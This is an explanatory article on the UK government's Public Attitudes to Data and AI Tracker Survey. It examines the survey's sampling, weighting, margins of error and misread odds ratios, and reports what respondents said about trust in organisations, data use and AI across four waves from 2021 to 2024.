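# The UK government's Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey

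## Who runs the survey and whom it represents

The Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey is a series of surveys in which the UK government asked adults what they think about the use of data about them, the organisations that hold it, and artificial intelligence. It ran in four waves between November 2021 and August 2024. Each wave consists of more than 4,000 online interviews and about 200 by telephone, and enough questions recur across waves for readers to track changes in opinion.

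The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body dating from 2018, began the survey and hired the research company Savanta, which carried out every wave. Announcing the first results in March 2022, CDEI argued that without public trust, organisations lack the confidence to invest in data-driven services and citizens are wary of data-sharing schemes. It wanted a repeated survey to see whether attitudes changed, and it described the tracker as the first in the world to follow attitudes to data and AI over time. By Wave 3, CDEI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) in February 2024. The minister Ian Murray (2025) later told Parliament, in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, that the renaming had not changed its remit.

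The dates and sample sizes below come from *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024), the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's report on Wave 4.

| Wave | Online fieldwork | Online interviews | Telephone fieldwork | Telephone interviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29 November to 20 December 2021 | 4,250 | 15 December 2021 to 14 January 2022 | 200 |
| 2 | 27 June to 18 July 2022 | 4,320 | 1 to 20 July 2022 | 200 |
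| 3 | 11 to 23 August 2023 | 4,225 | 15 August to 7 September 2023 | 209 |
| 4 | 15 July to 16 August 2024 | 4,947 | 15 July to 12 August 2024 | 200 |

CDEI had planned at the outset to run the survey "on a biannual basis". Only Wave 2 kept to a six-month interval.

### How Savanta made the samples

The online sample comes from a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys for small payments. CDEI explained in its user guide to the Wave 1 data that panellists join through opt-in emails, newsletters and social media, and confirm their registration twice before they receive invitations. Cint, which supplies survey respondents, provided the online sample in Waves 2 and 4.

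Savanta then set quotas, or target numbers of respondents, by age, gender, region, ethnicity and socio-economic grade. Socio-economic grade classifies people by occupation, and the reports usually combine the grades into ABC1 (professional, managerial and clerical workers) and C2DE (manual workers and people without paid work). Once a group's quota is full, the survey accepts no more volunteers from that group. Some quotas interlock. In Wave 4, for instance, Savanta monitored age and ethnicity together so that the ethnic minority respondents could not all be young. It also excluded Wave 1 participants from Wave 2, since answering one long questionnaire about data may change how a person answers the next.

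Quotas never fill exactly, so Savanta weighted the responses to correct the remaining imbalances. If a group makes up 9% of adults but only 6% of respondents, each of its members counts as one and a half people. Savanta used RIM weighting, which adjusts the weights to match the target for age, then gender, then region and so on, and repeats the cycle until the sample meets all the targets at once. The targets come from official population estimates and the census. They changed in Wave 4, when results from the 2021 and 2022 censuses replaced those from 2011, and the weighted share of White respondents was 85%, compared with 89% in Wave 2. The effect on trends should be small. If White and other respondents differ by 15 percentage points on a question, a four-point shift in the mix changes the total by 0.6 points.

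CDEI and the RTA therefore used "representative" in a narrow sense, to mean that the weighted online sample has the same proportions as the UK adult population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and socio-economic grade. The sample may not match the population in other ways, such as hours spent online or readiness to hand over personal details. Reading the results as the views of UK adults requires assuming that, within each group, people who join panels think like people who don't. That is a large assumption for a survey about data, because every panellist has already agreed to give a company contact details and opinions in return for money. CDEI conceded in the Wave 1 guide that online panels have limits "especially for researching topics such as attitudes towards data and AI", though it was referring to the absence of people who do not use the internet.

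The telephone sample is meant to fill that gap. Interviewers worked from a purchased list of names and read out five statements about rarely using email, feeling uneasy about online banking and similar tasks, preferring shops to websites, having trouble with smartphones and other devices, and relying on relatives or friends for help with the internet.

Anyone who agreed with three of them, or did not do the activities they described, qualified. The reports call this group the digitally disengaged, or before Wave 4 people with "very low digital familiarity". The screening questions admit some internet users, although CDEI described the group at the launch as people without access to the internet. For example, someone who reads email every day qualifies if he avoids online banking, prefers to buy in shops and asks his daughter for help with websites.

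In Wave 1 the telephone sample had no quotas or weights, and all its respondents were white. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2022), the Wave 2 report, introduced quotas and weights and reworded three of the screening statements. The weights have since made the telephone respondents resemble the digitally excluded people in Financial Lives, a large Financial Conduct Authority survey. CDEI warned readers not to compare Wave 1's telephone results with later ones.

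Savanta never merged the two samples, so a percentage that the reports give for "UK adults" is a percentage of the online sample. The effect of leaving out the telephone sample depends on the question and the age group. In a separate survey of 2025/26, DSIT (2026) found that 95% of adults had used the internet in the previous three months, but only 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 or over. The online figures therefore leave out more than half of the oldest group. The effect on the national figures is much smaller. In Wave 4, trust in the government was 38% online and 22% by telephone, so if the missing 5% of adults answer like the telephone sample, the true total is about 37%.

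### What outside statisticians asked

CDEI heard such doubts within a year of the first interviews, from Better Statistics and, through it, from the Office for Statistics Regulation, the watchdog for official statistics. Research Live (2021) described Better Statistics as a social enterprise founded by the statistician Tony Dent. In a letter to Dent of 3 October 2022, Humpherson (2022), the regulator's director general, said he had asked CDEI's director about the survey's representativeness and how CDEI communicated the survey's technical aspects. He said CDEI had responded "positively, albeit informally", met his staff and was open to making improvements. He decided to wait for the next report instead of pursuing the matter formally.

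By the end of that month Better Statistics was working with Savanta and CDEI on an analysis of response rates, meant to make later waves more representative. Dent told the regulator that this had possibly come too late to improve Wave 2 much, and that the research team had withheld nothing he asked for. The Wave 2 report was then published, with thanks to both bodies for their "ongoing support and advice". In November, Humpherson (2022) welcomed the exchange in a second letter. The letters do not include the findings of the analysis. The Wave 4 report's account of sampling still gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell what share of invited panellists accepted.

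### Margins of error

For a simple random sample, the margin of error of a percentage at the 95% confidence level is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 1.4 percentage points for Wave 4's 4,947 online respondents and 6.9 for its 200 telephone respondents. Some telephone questions went to far fewer people, such as the one on AI's expected impact, which had 77 respondents and so a margin of at most 11.2 points.

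Comparisons between waves are subject to the sampling error of both. In the online survey, a change has to exceed about two percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. In the telephone survey it has to reach about eight, so the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit attached no significance to a five-point fall in the digitally disengaged group's trust in the government between Waves 3 and 4.

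Weighting widens these margins. In Wave 4, Savanta deliberately boosted the samples in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland so that each could have its own results. It interviewed 530 people in Northern Ireland, where a proportionate sample would have had 137, 501 in Wales instead of 231, and 511 in Scotland instead of 409. To correct for this, the UK total counts each respondent from Northern Ireland as about a quarter of a person and each from the East of England as nearly one and a half. Unequal weights reduce the effective sample size, which a standard approximation puts at (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each respondent's weight. With the twelve regional weights alone, this gives roughly 4,350 instead of 4,947, and the boosts account for nearly all of the loss. The other weights probably reduce it a little more.

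The margin of error for the whole UK rises slightly, from 1.4 to 1.5 percentage points, but in Northern Ireland, where Wave 2 had only 107 respondents, it falls from 9.5 points to 4.3.

This arithmetic covers only the error that comes from choosing a sample by chance, and strictly it holds only for random samples. In a random sample, the researcher picks names or addresses by chance from a list of the population, and everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. The researcher can use those chances to calculate how much results would vary across repeated samples. A quota sample has no such list, so nobody knows the chance that a given adult joined a panel, saw the invitation and answered before the quota filled. For most adults, who belong to no panel, the chance was zero. Suppose panellists are five points keener on AI than other people of the same age, gender, region, ethnicity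 and grade. The result would then be five points too high whether the survey had 5,000 respondents or 50,000. For this survey, the formula is best taken as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

Some of the differences that the reports call significant may be due to chance. The RTA reported only differences that passed a test at the 95% level, with allowance for weighting. But about one comparison in twenty passes such a test when no real difference exists, and the reports compare dozens of questions across age, region, grade and wave.

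### Odds ratios and slips in the reports

The reports also use logistic regression, which estimates how strongly a characteristic such as age or ethnicity is associated with a given answer when the other characteristics are held equal. It produces odds ratios, which the reports wrongly present as ratios of probabilities. In Wave 4, Black respondents had an odds ratio of 2.46, relative to White respondents, for agreeing that organisations face consequences when they misuse data. The RTA described this as "2.46 times as likely".

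The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. In the whole online sample, 40% agreed with the statement. White respondents were less inclined to agree than most other groups, so their figure must have been slightly lower, at about 38%, which gives odds of 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.46 gives odds of 1.51 for Black respondents, which is a probability of 1.51/2.51, or 60%. Black respondents were therefore about 1.6 times as likely to agree as White respondents. Treating the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities would wrongly put them at 93%. The estimate is imprecise because the sample had 189 Black respondents. The confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.79 to 3.39, which corresponds to a probability between 52% and 68% if 38% of White respondents agreed.

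The mistake goes back at least to Wave 2, where CDEI wrote that men were "1.45 times more likely" than women to expect AI to make the treatment of people in society fairer. Overall, 29% expected this. An odds ratio of 1.45 fits roughly 25% of women and 33% of men, which would make men about 1.3 times as likely as women to expect it. Both reports give the correct direction of the difference but overstate its size.

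Other slips in the Wave 4 report are clerical. Its overview gives the Welsh boost as 50 people, but the sample profile gives 501. The report has two starting dates for the online fieldwork (15 and 25 July) and two closing dates for the telephone interviews (9 and 12 August). Its three groups of online respondents, divided by digital engagement, add up to 4,225, the size of Wave 3's sample, so the numbers appear to be left over from the previous report. The report also swaps two figures on risk. In the main chapter, 57% of online respondents worry about insecure or stolen data and 54% about its sale for profit, but the chapter on the digitally disengaged reverses the two percentages. The main chapter is probably right, because the report gives 54% for sale for profit elsewhere too. None of these errors changes a finding, but it is worth checking a number against the published data tables before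 quoting it.

### After Wave 4

On 16 December 2024, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Public attitudes to data and AI*, the web page for the Wave 4 results, described the tracker as an annual survey. Five weeks later, the unit announced in a blog post, *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025), that it was being broken up. Its work on AI in the public sector went to the Government Digital Service, its work on AI assurance to a new AI Opportunities Unit, and its public attitudes team to DSIT's Digital Inclusion team.

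In July 2026 the government then closed DSIT itself and divided its functions among other departments, according to the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, the Government Digital Service to an expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), and science to the business department. Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed* lists digital inclusion among DCMS's new responsibilities, so the attitudes team has presumably moved there too. Two weeks after the announcement, MPs were still complaining that nobody could tell where DSIT's civil servants would end up, Times Higher Education reported in *‘Vital issues’ being missed in post-closure DSIT limbo, say MPs*.

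No fifth wave had appeared by early December 2026, and the government seems not to have announced that it had dropped the survey. The longest gap between earlier waves was about thirteen months, but more than two years have passed since the last interviews.

In the meantime DSIT had started another survey with some questions on the same subjects, the DSIT Public Engagement Survey, and published its first results six days before the fact sheet came out. Its design differs from the tracker's at almost every step. Verian did the fieldwork, according to the paper questionnaire. It drew 83,694 addresses at random from the Royal Mail's list and sent each a letter with login details for up to four people aged 16 or over. It then sent reminders, some with a paper questionnaire, mainly to deprived areas and to households where everyone was likely to be 65 or older. The final dataset has 30,698 respondents,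 including people who never go online. DSIT issued the results as official statistics, under the Code of Practice for Statistics, whereas it published the tracker's Wave 4 as "research and analysis". DSIT named the DCMS Participation Survey, not the tracker, as the earlier source for its figures on digital skills and broadband.

A randomly drawn sample can still be biased. DSIT estimates that only 21% of the adults at the sampled addresses replied, and they may differ from those who did not. But the response rate is known, and people outside the panels had a chance to take part.

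Results from the two designs are not interchangeable. When the former business department, BEIS, moved its own attitudes tracker to random addresses in 2021, it told readers not to compare the new results with those from online panels. Two figures suggest how much the results may differ here. In summer 2024, six in ten of the tracker's online respondents had used a chatbot in the previous three months. In winter 2025/26, 56% of DSIT's random sample reported using AI that produces human-like text or speech. The questions differ, and "chatbot" may have made some respondents think of the help windows on bank and shop websites. Still, one would expect the later figure to be clearly higher, because such tools had spread for well over a year in between. An online panel whose members are more comfortable with technology than the general public would explain why it is not.

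## What people said about data, trust and AI

Savanta asked how far people generally trust an organisation "to act in your best interest". It also measured trust by asking them to rate the same organisation on five things it might do with data: keep it safe, improve products and services with it, benefit society with it, let people make decisions about its use, and be open about what it does. The reports call anyone who holds or uses data about people a "data actor". All online respondents answered the general question, but only about half answered the data questions about any one organisation. Percentages are for the online sample unless stated otherwise.

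### General trust and trust with data

On the general question on trust, the NHS has scored highest in every wave, with 89% in Waves 1 and 2 and 85% in Waves 3 and 4. Trust in academic researchers was 76% in both the first and last waves. Trust in social media companies fell from 36% in Wave 1 to 33% in Wave 4, when no other organisation scored lower. Trust in the government fell from 40% to 33% and then 31%, before rising to 38%.

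The ranking on the data questions is similar. After Wave 2, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, then still CDEI, called trust in organisations' use of data "strongly related" to overall trust in them. The unit made a stronger claim in its infographic *Public Attitudes to Data and AI, Wave 4*, that overall trust "shaped" trust with data. A correlation can't establish that. People may trust the NHS with their records because they like the NHS, or they may think well of organisations because those organisations have treated their data properly.

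Some results suggest that trusting an organisation with data is distinct from trusting it in general. In the Wave 1 report, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker Survey* (2022), local independent businesses were second only to the NHS for general trust, but people had much less confidence in what these businesses do with data, perhaps because they like the businesses but doubt their technology. In Wave 2, 33% trusted the government in general and about 40% trusted it with data, whereas the NHS (89% and 73%), academic researchers (78% and 61%) and big technology companies (57% and 43%) were all trusted less with data than in general.

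Lack of knowledge may explain part of this. In Wave 1, 52% said they knew little or nothing about how organisations collect and use data about them. People who don't know tend to give middling answers, which would pull high scores down and low scores up. But that wouldn't change the order of the organisations, so it doesn't explain where local businesses ranked.

General trust in an organisation and trust in its use of data can also move separately. Between Waves 3 and 4, general trust in the NHS stayed at 85%, but the share trusting it to improve services with data fell from 78% to 73%. Trust in it to use data to benefit society fell from 75% to 72%, and trust in its openness fell from 72% to 69%. Half the sample answered these questions, so chance alone could produce changes of about two and a half points, and only the first fall is well above that. A leak of NHS patient data made the news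 in June 2024, a month before the Wave 4 interviews. However, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit listed no fall in trust in the NHS to keep data safe, which is where one would expect a leak to do damage first.

Trust varied little across the five actions. In Wave 4, trust in the government ranged only from 41% to 48%. The questions probably measure mostly a general feeling about the organisation, and to a lesser extent attitudes specific to data. General trust also doesn't fully determine what people will agree to. In Wave 1, 84% of those who trusted the NHS were comfortable giving it personal information to develop new treatments, but so were 51% of those who did not trust it.

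### The election and trust in the government

At the UK general election on 4 July 2024, Labour replaced the Conservatives after fourteen years. Online fieldwork for Wave 4 began eleven days later. The change of government is the obvious explanation for the rise from 31% to 38%, and several details support it.

Trust in the other organisations did not rise by a similar amount. Trust in the government also rose by four to six points on all five data actions at the same time, before the new ministers could have changed much about how departments handle data. The rise was largest among people aged 35 to 54, from 26% to 38%, followed by those aged 18 to 34, from 34% to 41%. The RTA gave no figure for people aged 55 and over, but the other figures imply that their trust rose only from about 33% to about 36%. Older voters were the Conservatives' strongest group at that election, so this is roughly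 the pattern to expect from a change of government. The earlier fall also fits, because Boris Johnson announced his resignation as prime minister in the middle of the Wave 2 fieldwork.

The election is a much more likely explanation for the recovery in trust than any change in data practice, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Savanta interviewed nobody between September 2023 and July 2024, so trust may have started to recover before the election. Comparing people by how they voted would be a better test than comparing them by age.

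After the rise, general trust in the government was still two points below its Wave 1 level, and results on the data questions were mostly back where they began. Trust in the government's openness about data, for instance, fell from 41% to 35%, then rose to 37% and 41%. The RTA's phrase "growing public trust" is accurate for the last year of the series but not for the whole series. A figure that moves this much with politics is also a poor guide to whether people approve of a particular data scheme.

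### Opinions on the use of data

The table gives the percentage of online respondents who agreed with each statement. The last row covers only those who recalled a recent news story about data.

| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 | Wave 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data is useful for products and services that benefit me | 51 | 53 | 57 | 58 |
| Collecting and analysing data is good for society | 40 | 39 | 44 | 44 |
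| I have control over who uses my data and how | 33 | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Organisations that misuse data are held accountable | – | 41 | 45 | 40 |
| All groups in society benefit equally from data use | 31 | 26 | 33 | 31 |
| The news story I recall was mainly negative | 37 | 53 | 65 | 56 |

Wave 1 has no figure for accountability because Savanta asked about the government and the private sector separately in that wave. The table uses the Wave 2 figures published at the time, two of which differ by a point from those in later reports.

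The clearest trend, shown in the first row, is that more people see some use in data for themselves. The increase of seven points over the series is well beyond sampling error. Belief that data is good for society rose only between Waves 2 and 3. Confidence that organisations face consequences for misuse rose and then fell back. This confidence does not always go with a favourable view of data. In Wave 4, people in the C2DE grades were more likely than those in ABC1 to believe that organisations are held accountable and that they themselves have control over their data, but less likely to see benefits for themselves or society.

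News of data breaches at the Police Service of Northern Ireland and the Electoral Commission may have raised the Wave 3 figure for negative stories, because the survey ran in August 2023, when both were being reported. In that wave, 36% of people who had seen a story mentioned a breach or leak, compared with 17% in Wave 4. In Wave 2, Savanta recorded whether the story was negative for 1,678 of the 1,725 people who had seen one. In Wave 3 it did so for only 1,303 of 2,014, apparently because the rest could not remember what the story was about. If bad news is easier to remember, as it may well be, the rise from 53% to 65% exaggerates the change in what people had seen.

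### What people knew, hoped and feared about AI

The share of people online who had heard of artificial intelligence rose from 89% in Wave 2 to 95% in Wave 3 and 96% in Wave 4. The share who said they could explain it at least partially rose from 56% to 66% and then 71%. These figures are self-reported, and CDEI had expected some "overclaim" from the start. In Wave 4, only 15% said they could explain AI in detail, and 25% said they knew a fair amount or more about the use of data to train it.

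Chatbot use also grew between Waves 3 and 4. The share using one at least monthly rose from 34% to 40% in private life and from 24% to 28% at work. In Wave 4, 44% used one at least monthly in either setting.

Even as AI became more familiar, people became more likely to call it "scary", the most common answer when they were asked for one word that described their feelings about it. The RTA compared the raw counts, 292 in Wave 2 and 444 in Wave 4, but the number of valid answers varied. As a share of those answers, "scary" rose from 9% in Wave 2 to 12% in Wave 3 and 14% in Wave 4, and "worried" rose from 5% to 7% and then 9%. "Robot" fell from 7% to 3%, presumably because people now pictured chatbots rather than science fiction. "Good" also rose, from under 2% in Wave 3 to nearly 4% in Wave 4.

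Some people who described AI as "scary" still expected it to be good for society. In Wave 3, 53 of the people who expected AI to be very good for society wrote "scary", more than wrote "interest" (42) or "excited" (31).

When the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit let people choose up to three specific AI risks in Wave 3, the most common choice was the loss of jobs, at 45%, while 35% chose a loss of human creativity and problem-solving and 34% chose humans losing control of AI. Only 14% chose biased AI and unfair outcomes. In response to a separate Wave 4 question about AI's effects in particular areas, 40% expected a negative effect on job opportunities for people like themselves, and 44% expected one on the trustworthiness of online news and information. Majorities expected AI to help with monitoring climate change (54%) and with healthcare (52%).

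Healthcare also topped the list of areas where people want governments to manage AI carefully, with 29% in Wave 4, ahead of the military (26%) and banking and finance (25%). In Wave 2, healthcare and policing had tied for first at 31%. The RTA suggested that falls in healthcare, policing and social care might reflect growing confidence in how public services govern AI, but that is hard to infer from this question because respondents ranked only their top three areas. Someone who became more worried about banking could drop healthcare from their top three without being any less worried about it.

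### Two changes that look like trends

The share of respondents who chose insecure or stolen data as a risk of data use rose from 28% in Wave 2 to 57% in Wave 3, but the question changed between the waves. In Wave 2 people had to pick the single greatest risk from a list, and from Wave 3 they could pick up to three. Someone who worried most about companies selling data and next about hackers would count only towards selling in Wave 2 but towards both in Wave 3, without having changed her mind. The figure for selling rose similarly, from 24% to 55%.

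Results can be validly compared only between waves on the same side of the change. Concern about hacking rose from 25% to 28% between Waves 1 and 2 and stayed at 57% between Waves 3 and 4. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *The tide is changing* (2023), a blog post on the Wave 3 results, described the methodology as consistent across three waves so that readers could compare "data points year on year". That description is broadly fair for the online sampling but not for this question.

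The other case concerns AI's overall effect on society, which respondents scored from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). The positive share rose from 14% in Wave 3 to 43% in Wave 4, and the negative share from 25% to 33%. Both rose because the RTA had widened the score bands, from 8–10 to 6–10 for "positive" and from 0–3 to 0–4 for "negative". The change is in a footnote to the report.

Suppose 100 people answer as follows, and give exactly the same scores a year later.

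| Score | People | Old band | New band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 25 | Negative | Negative |
| 4 | 8 | Neutral | Negative |
| 5 | 20 | Neutral | Neutral |
| 6–7 | 29 | Neutral | Positive |
| 8–10 | 14 | Positive | Positive |
| Don't know | 4 | – | – |

The same opinions count as 14 positive and 25 negative under the old bands, but as 43 positive (14 + 29) and 33 negative (25 + 8) under the new ones.

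The two results are compatible with no change, but also with a large rise or a large fall. In the published Wave 3 bands, 58% of people scored between 4 and 7, so the share scoring 6 or more could have been anything from 14% to 72%, compared with 43% in Wave 4.

The telephone results show how much the bands matter. In Wave 2, 3% of telephone respondents were negative about AI's effect on society and 68% were neutral, which leaves at most 29% positive. The Wave 4 report, however, puts that Wave 2 positive share at 64%. The RTA must have recalculated the old answers with the new bands.

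On questions whose wording stayed the same, opinion among online respondents appears to have changed little between Waves 3 and 4. The share expecting AI to be good for healthcare went from 51% to 52%, and for education from 39% to 41%. The share expecting it to harm job opportunities fell from 43% to 40%. Opinion had clearly become more negative between Waves 2 and 3. The share expecting a negative effect on society rose from 20% to 25%, using the same response bands in both waves, and the share expecting a negative effect on job opportunities rose from 34% to 43%.

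The share of Wave 3 respondents who scored 6 or more would give a direct answer. Readers can look for it in the wave-on-wave data tables that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit published with the Wave 4 report, or calculate it from the raw data on the unit's Wave 3 page. Anyone calculating it should check the base, because the Wave 3 figures appear to leave out people who had never heard of AI, while the Wave 4 report gives the whole online sample as its base.

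### The digitally disengaged

Only 69 to 97 of Wave 4's 200 telephone respondents answered the data questions about any one organisation, but some gaps are too wide to be explained by chance. The digitally disengaged reported almost as much general trust in the NHS as the online sample (80% against 85%), but far less in academic researchers (42% against 76%), the government (22% against 38%) and social media companies (6% against 33%). Among the 76 who answered about the government's handling of data, 25% trusted it to keep data safe, compared with 48% online.

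In Wave 4, 56% of telephone respondents agreed that collecting and analysing data is good for society, compared with 44% online, though fewer saw benefits for themselves (49% against 58%). Among telephone respondents, the gap between expected benefits to society and to themselves was wider for AI. In both samples, 43% expected AI to be good for society, but only 17% of telephone respondents expected it to be good for them personally, compared with 39% online, and 51% of telephone respondents expected it to be bad for them. People who avoid online banking may reasonably suspect that the benefits of AI will go to others.

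The base of 77 for those AI figures is puzzlingly low, because the question was for people who had heard of AI, and 85% of the telephone sample had. Either about half of them skipped it or the number is a misprint. In either case, the gap between the telephone and online samples on personal impact is well outside the margin of error.

The Wave 4 report makes an invalid comparison between telephone and online respondents. The RTA concluded that the digitally disengaged, who were interviewed by telephone, were far more likely to see risks in data use, because 92% of them named insecure data and 93% named the sale of data for profit, compared with little more than half of online respondents. But the telephone percentages for six risks add up to 523, and the total could not exceed 300 if each person chose at most three. Telephone respondents must therefore have judged each risk separately, while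 online respondents chose up to three. It is much easier to agree that something is a risk than to rank it among the three greatest.

The interview method may also have affected the answers. Some people give more agreeable answers to an interviewer than to a screen, so the RTA advised caution in comparing the samples. This tendency might have raised telephone respondents' agreement that data is good for society, but it is less likely to explain why so few of them trusted the government.

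### UK opinion since Wave 4

Wave 4's answers date from the summer of 2024, which is a long time ago for questions about AI. *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, covered eight uses of AI, six of them repeated from 2022/23. It came out in March 2025, so its interviews were at most some months later than the tracker's. The share of people worried about AI deciding who is eligible for welfare benefits such as Universal Credit had risen from 44% to 59%. In slides on the results, the institute added that concern was increasing although people saw benefits in AI, and that many reported encountering harms from AI-generated content.

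That rise comes from the institute's own series, which uses different questions, so it can't be used to extend the tracker's. But it makes the tracker's 43% harder to read as a surge of optimism. In the tracker, too, more people in Wave 4 than before wanted AI in welfare benefits to be carefully managed.

DSIT's Public Engagement Survey found widespread use of AI in 2025/26, but that is little evidence of approval. The tracker's respondents took up chatbots and continued to call AI scary. DSIT warned readers not to compare the Public Engagement Survey's results directly even with those of the Participation Survey, which had covered some of the same topics a year earlier.

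## What people choose when uses of data and AI are compared

A person can trust the NHS, dislike being identifiable and want strict rules at once. Asking about each separately doesn't show which matters most when they conflict. Every wave of the tracker therefore included a conjoint experiment, in which online respondents repeatedly chose between two described scenarios. Telephone respondents did not take part, so the results leave out the digitally disengaged.

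| Wave | Subject of the scenarios | What varied | Pairs per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An organisation using personal data | Organisation, data and its identifiability, purpose, rules | 6 |
| 2 | Government sharing data | Identifiability, transparency, review | 5 |
| 3 | Uses of AI | Use, benefit, risk | 5 |
| 4 | One organisation sharing data with another | Both organisations, purpose, safeguard | 6 |

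### From a choice to a score

In Wave 1, respondents compared pairs of data uses and picked the one for which they would be more willing to share their data. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published an example pair. In option A, the NHS uses basic information such as gender and age, averaged across the population so that nobody is identifiable, to improve government policies under strict rules. In option B, banks use location data from people's phones, which identifies them personally, to create new products and services under no rules.

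Most people would presumably pick A, but that choice alone would reveal little about why, because A has the more trusted organisation, the safer data and the stricter rules. CDEI's survey therefore combined the features at random. In another pair, the NHS might want identifiable location data under no rules while a social media company promises strict ones. Over some 25,000 choices, the NHS appears about as often with strict rules as without any, and the other features balance out in the same way. So the share of NHS scenarios that people chose measures the effect of the NHS itself. People chose 69% of the NHS scenarios and 36% of those with social media companies. Scenarios with a feature that had no effect would be chosen 50% of the time.

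From Wave 2 on, the analysts fitted a statistical model that gives each feature a number for its appeal. A scenario's total appeal, U, is the sum of the numbers for its features. In the standard form of such a model, the probability that someone chooses A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

The probability of choosing A is 50% if the two totals are equal and 73% if A's is higher by 1. Five or six choices are too few to establish one person's tastes, so the analysts used hierarchical Bayesian estimation, which infers the rest from the average of the whole sample, adjusted for how that person's choices differ from it. They then converted appeal into scores from 0 (never chosen) to 100 (always chosen).

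The formula uses only the difference between the totals. If A is ahead by 1, someone who would refuse both options has the same 73% chance of choosing it as someone who would accept either. A score of 70 therefore means that a feature usually beats the alternatives on the list, not that 70% of people would accept it. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit warned in Wave 4 that people could not refuse to share their data and might be picking the "least bad" scenario. Many conjoint studies add a "neither" option to measure acceptance as well, but the tracker did not.

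### Anonymity and expert review

In Wave 1, people preferred to share anonymised or averaged data rather than data that identified them. They preferred strict rules to "some" rules, and were much less willing to share data if there were no rules. They were most willing to share basic information, but made little distinction between health records, income, websites visited and location.

Wave 2 focused on how data sharing is governed. Half the sample considered sharing within government, and the other half considered sharing between government and private companies. The two options in a pair could differ in how identifiable the data was, what information was available about the sharing, and how the sharing was reviewed.

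Whether people could be identified from the data had the largest effect on their choices, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), later renamed the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. People preferred to have personal details removed even if the data could then no longer be used to help individuals. This was especially important to White respondents and people aged 45 and over. People preferred review by experts to review by the public, review by the organisation holding the data, or no review. Respondents who distrusted the organisations in the survey had stronger preferences than others for both anonymity and expert review. CDEI showed the scores in charts but, unlike in later waves, did not include a table.

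CDEI's conclusion that people would rather delegate consent than manage their own privacy goes beyond the experiment, because none of the review options let people decide about their own data. The same survey asked directly what would make people more comfortable sharing personal data to check algorithms for fairness. 60% said a tool for approving requests case by case would, compared with 54% for independent experts and 40% for a group of ordinary citizens. Among those unwilling to share such data, the tool was the most popular measure, at 51%. People seem to prefer experts to other outsiders, but not necessarily to making the decision themselves.

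### Uses of AI

In Wave 3, each scenario combined a use of AI with a possible benefit and a possible risk. For half the sample, the scenario also included a safeguard against that risk. The table gives the scores for the six uses.

| AI would be used to... | Risk only | Risk and safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detect cancer from an x-ray scan | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Identify people who need help with energy bills | 61.4 | 58.3 |
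| Assess eligibility for welfare benefits | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Screen CVs for jobs | 40.4 | 42.1 |
| Mark students' homework | 33.2 | 34.2 |
| Assess the risk of failing to repay a loan | 32.8 | 35.5 |

What AI was used for accounted for 60.9% of the influence on people's choices without safeguards and 63.5% with them. Risks accounted for about 24% in both cases, and benefits for 14.9% without safeguards and 12.7% with them. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit suggested that worries about fairness might explain the low scores for homework and loans. Another possible explanation is that people dislike having a machine judge them. In the two popular uses, AI finds people who need help, while in the other four it assesses someone's work, character or claim. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

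Among the benefits, only "less likely to unfairly discriminate" scored above 50, at 54.5 without safeguards. "Cheaper" scored lowest, at 47.6. According to the unit, benefits had a small effect because people already assume AI is faster or more accurate at a task such as reading scans, so they learn nothing new from being told that it is. This explanation seems plausible for the cancer use, but less so for the homework use.

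### Whether safeguards eased concern

In its summary of Wave 3, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit concluded that measures to reduce risks can help relieve public concern. It based this on how the scores for the six risks changed when a safeguard was added.

| Risk | Safeguard | Risk only | Risk and safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information could be stolen | It is safe and secure | 38.2 | 46.2 |
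| AI may be unfair to some groups | Any bias is found and corrected as far as possible | 43.3 | 44.7 |
| Hard to know who is responsible for mistakes | A human is always responsible | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Decisions will be difficult to challenge | People can appeal | 52.3 | 51.4 |
| Hard to understand how AI decides | Reasons can be explained | 56.0 | 47.9 |
| People won't know AI is being used | Its use is made clear | 59.8 | 53.0 |
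| **Average** | | **50.1** | **50.0** |

The average score could hardly have changed, because people always chose one scenario over another. Those who saw safeguards compared two scenarios that each had one. Even if the safeguards had made every use of AI far more acceptable, the scores would still average 50.

The gap between the highest and lowest scores did narrow, from 21.6 points to 12.1. The experiment doesn't show whether safeguards made people more or less comfortable, because either could narrow the gap. Suppose someone's comfort with two risks is 2 and 6 out of 10. Safeguards that raise these scores to 7 and 8 reduce the gap from four points to one, but so do clumsy safeguards that remind her of the dangers and lower the scores to 1 and 2.

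The scores for hidden AI are easy to misread for the same reason. "People won't know AI is being used" was the highest-scoring risk, presumably because people find it less alarming than stolen data, not because they like secrecy. Its score fell when the scenario included a promise of disclosure, but that doesn't necessarily mean the promise put anyone off. The safeguards against other risks may have reassured people more.

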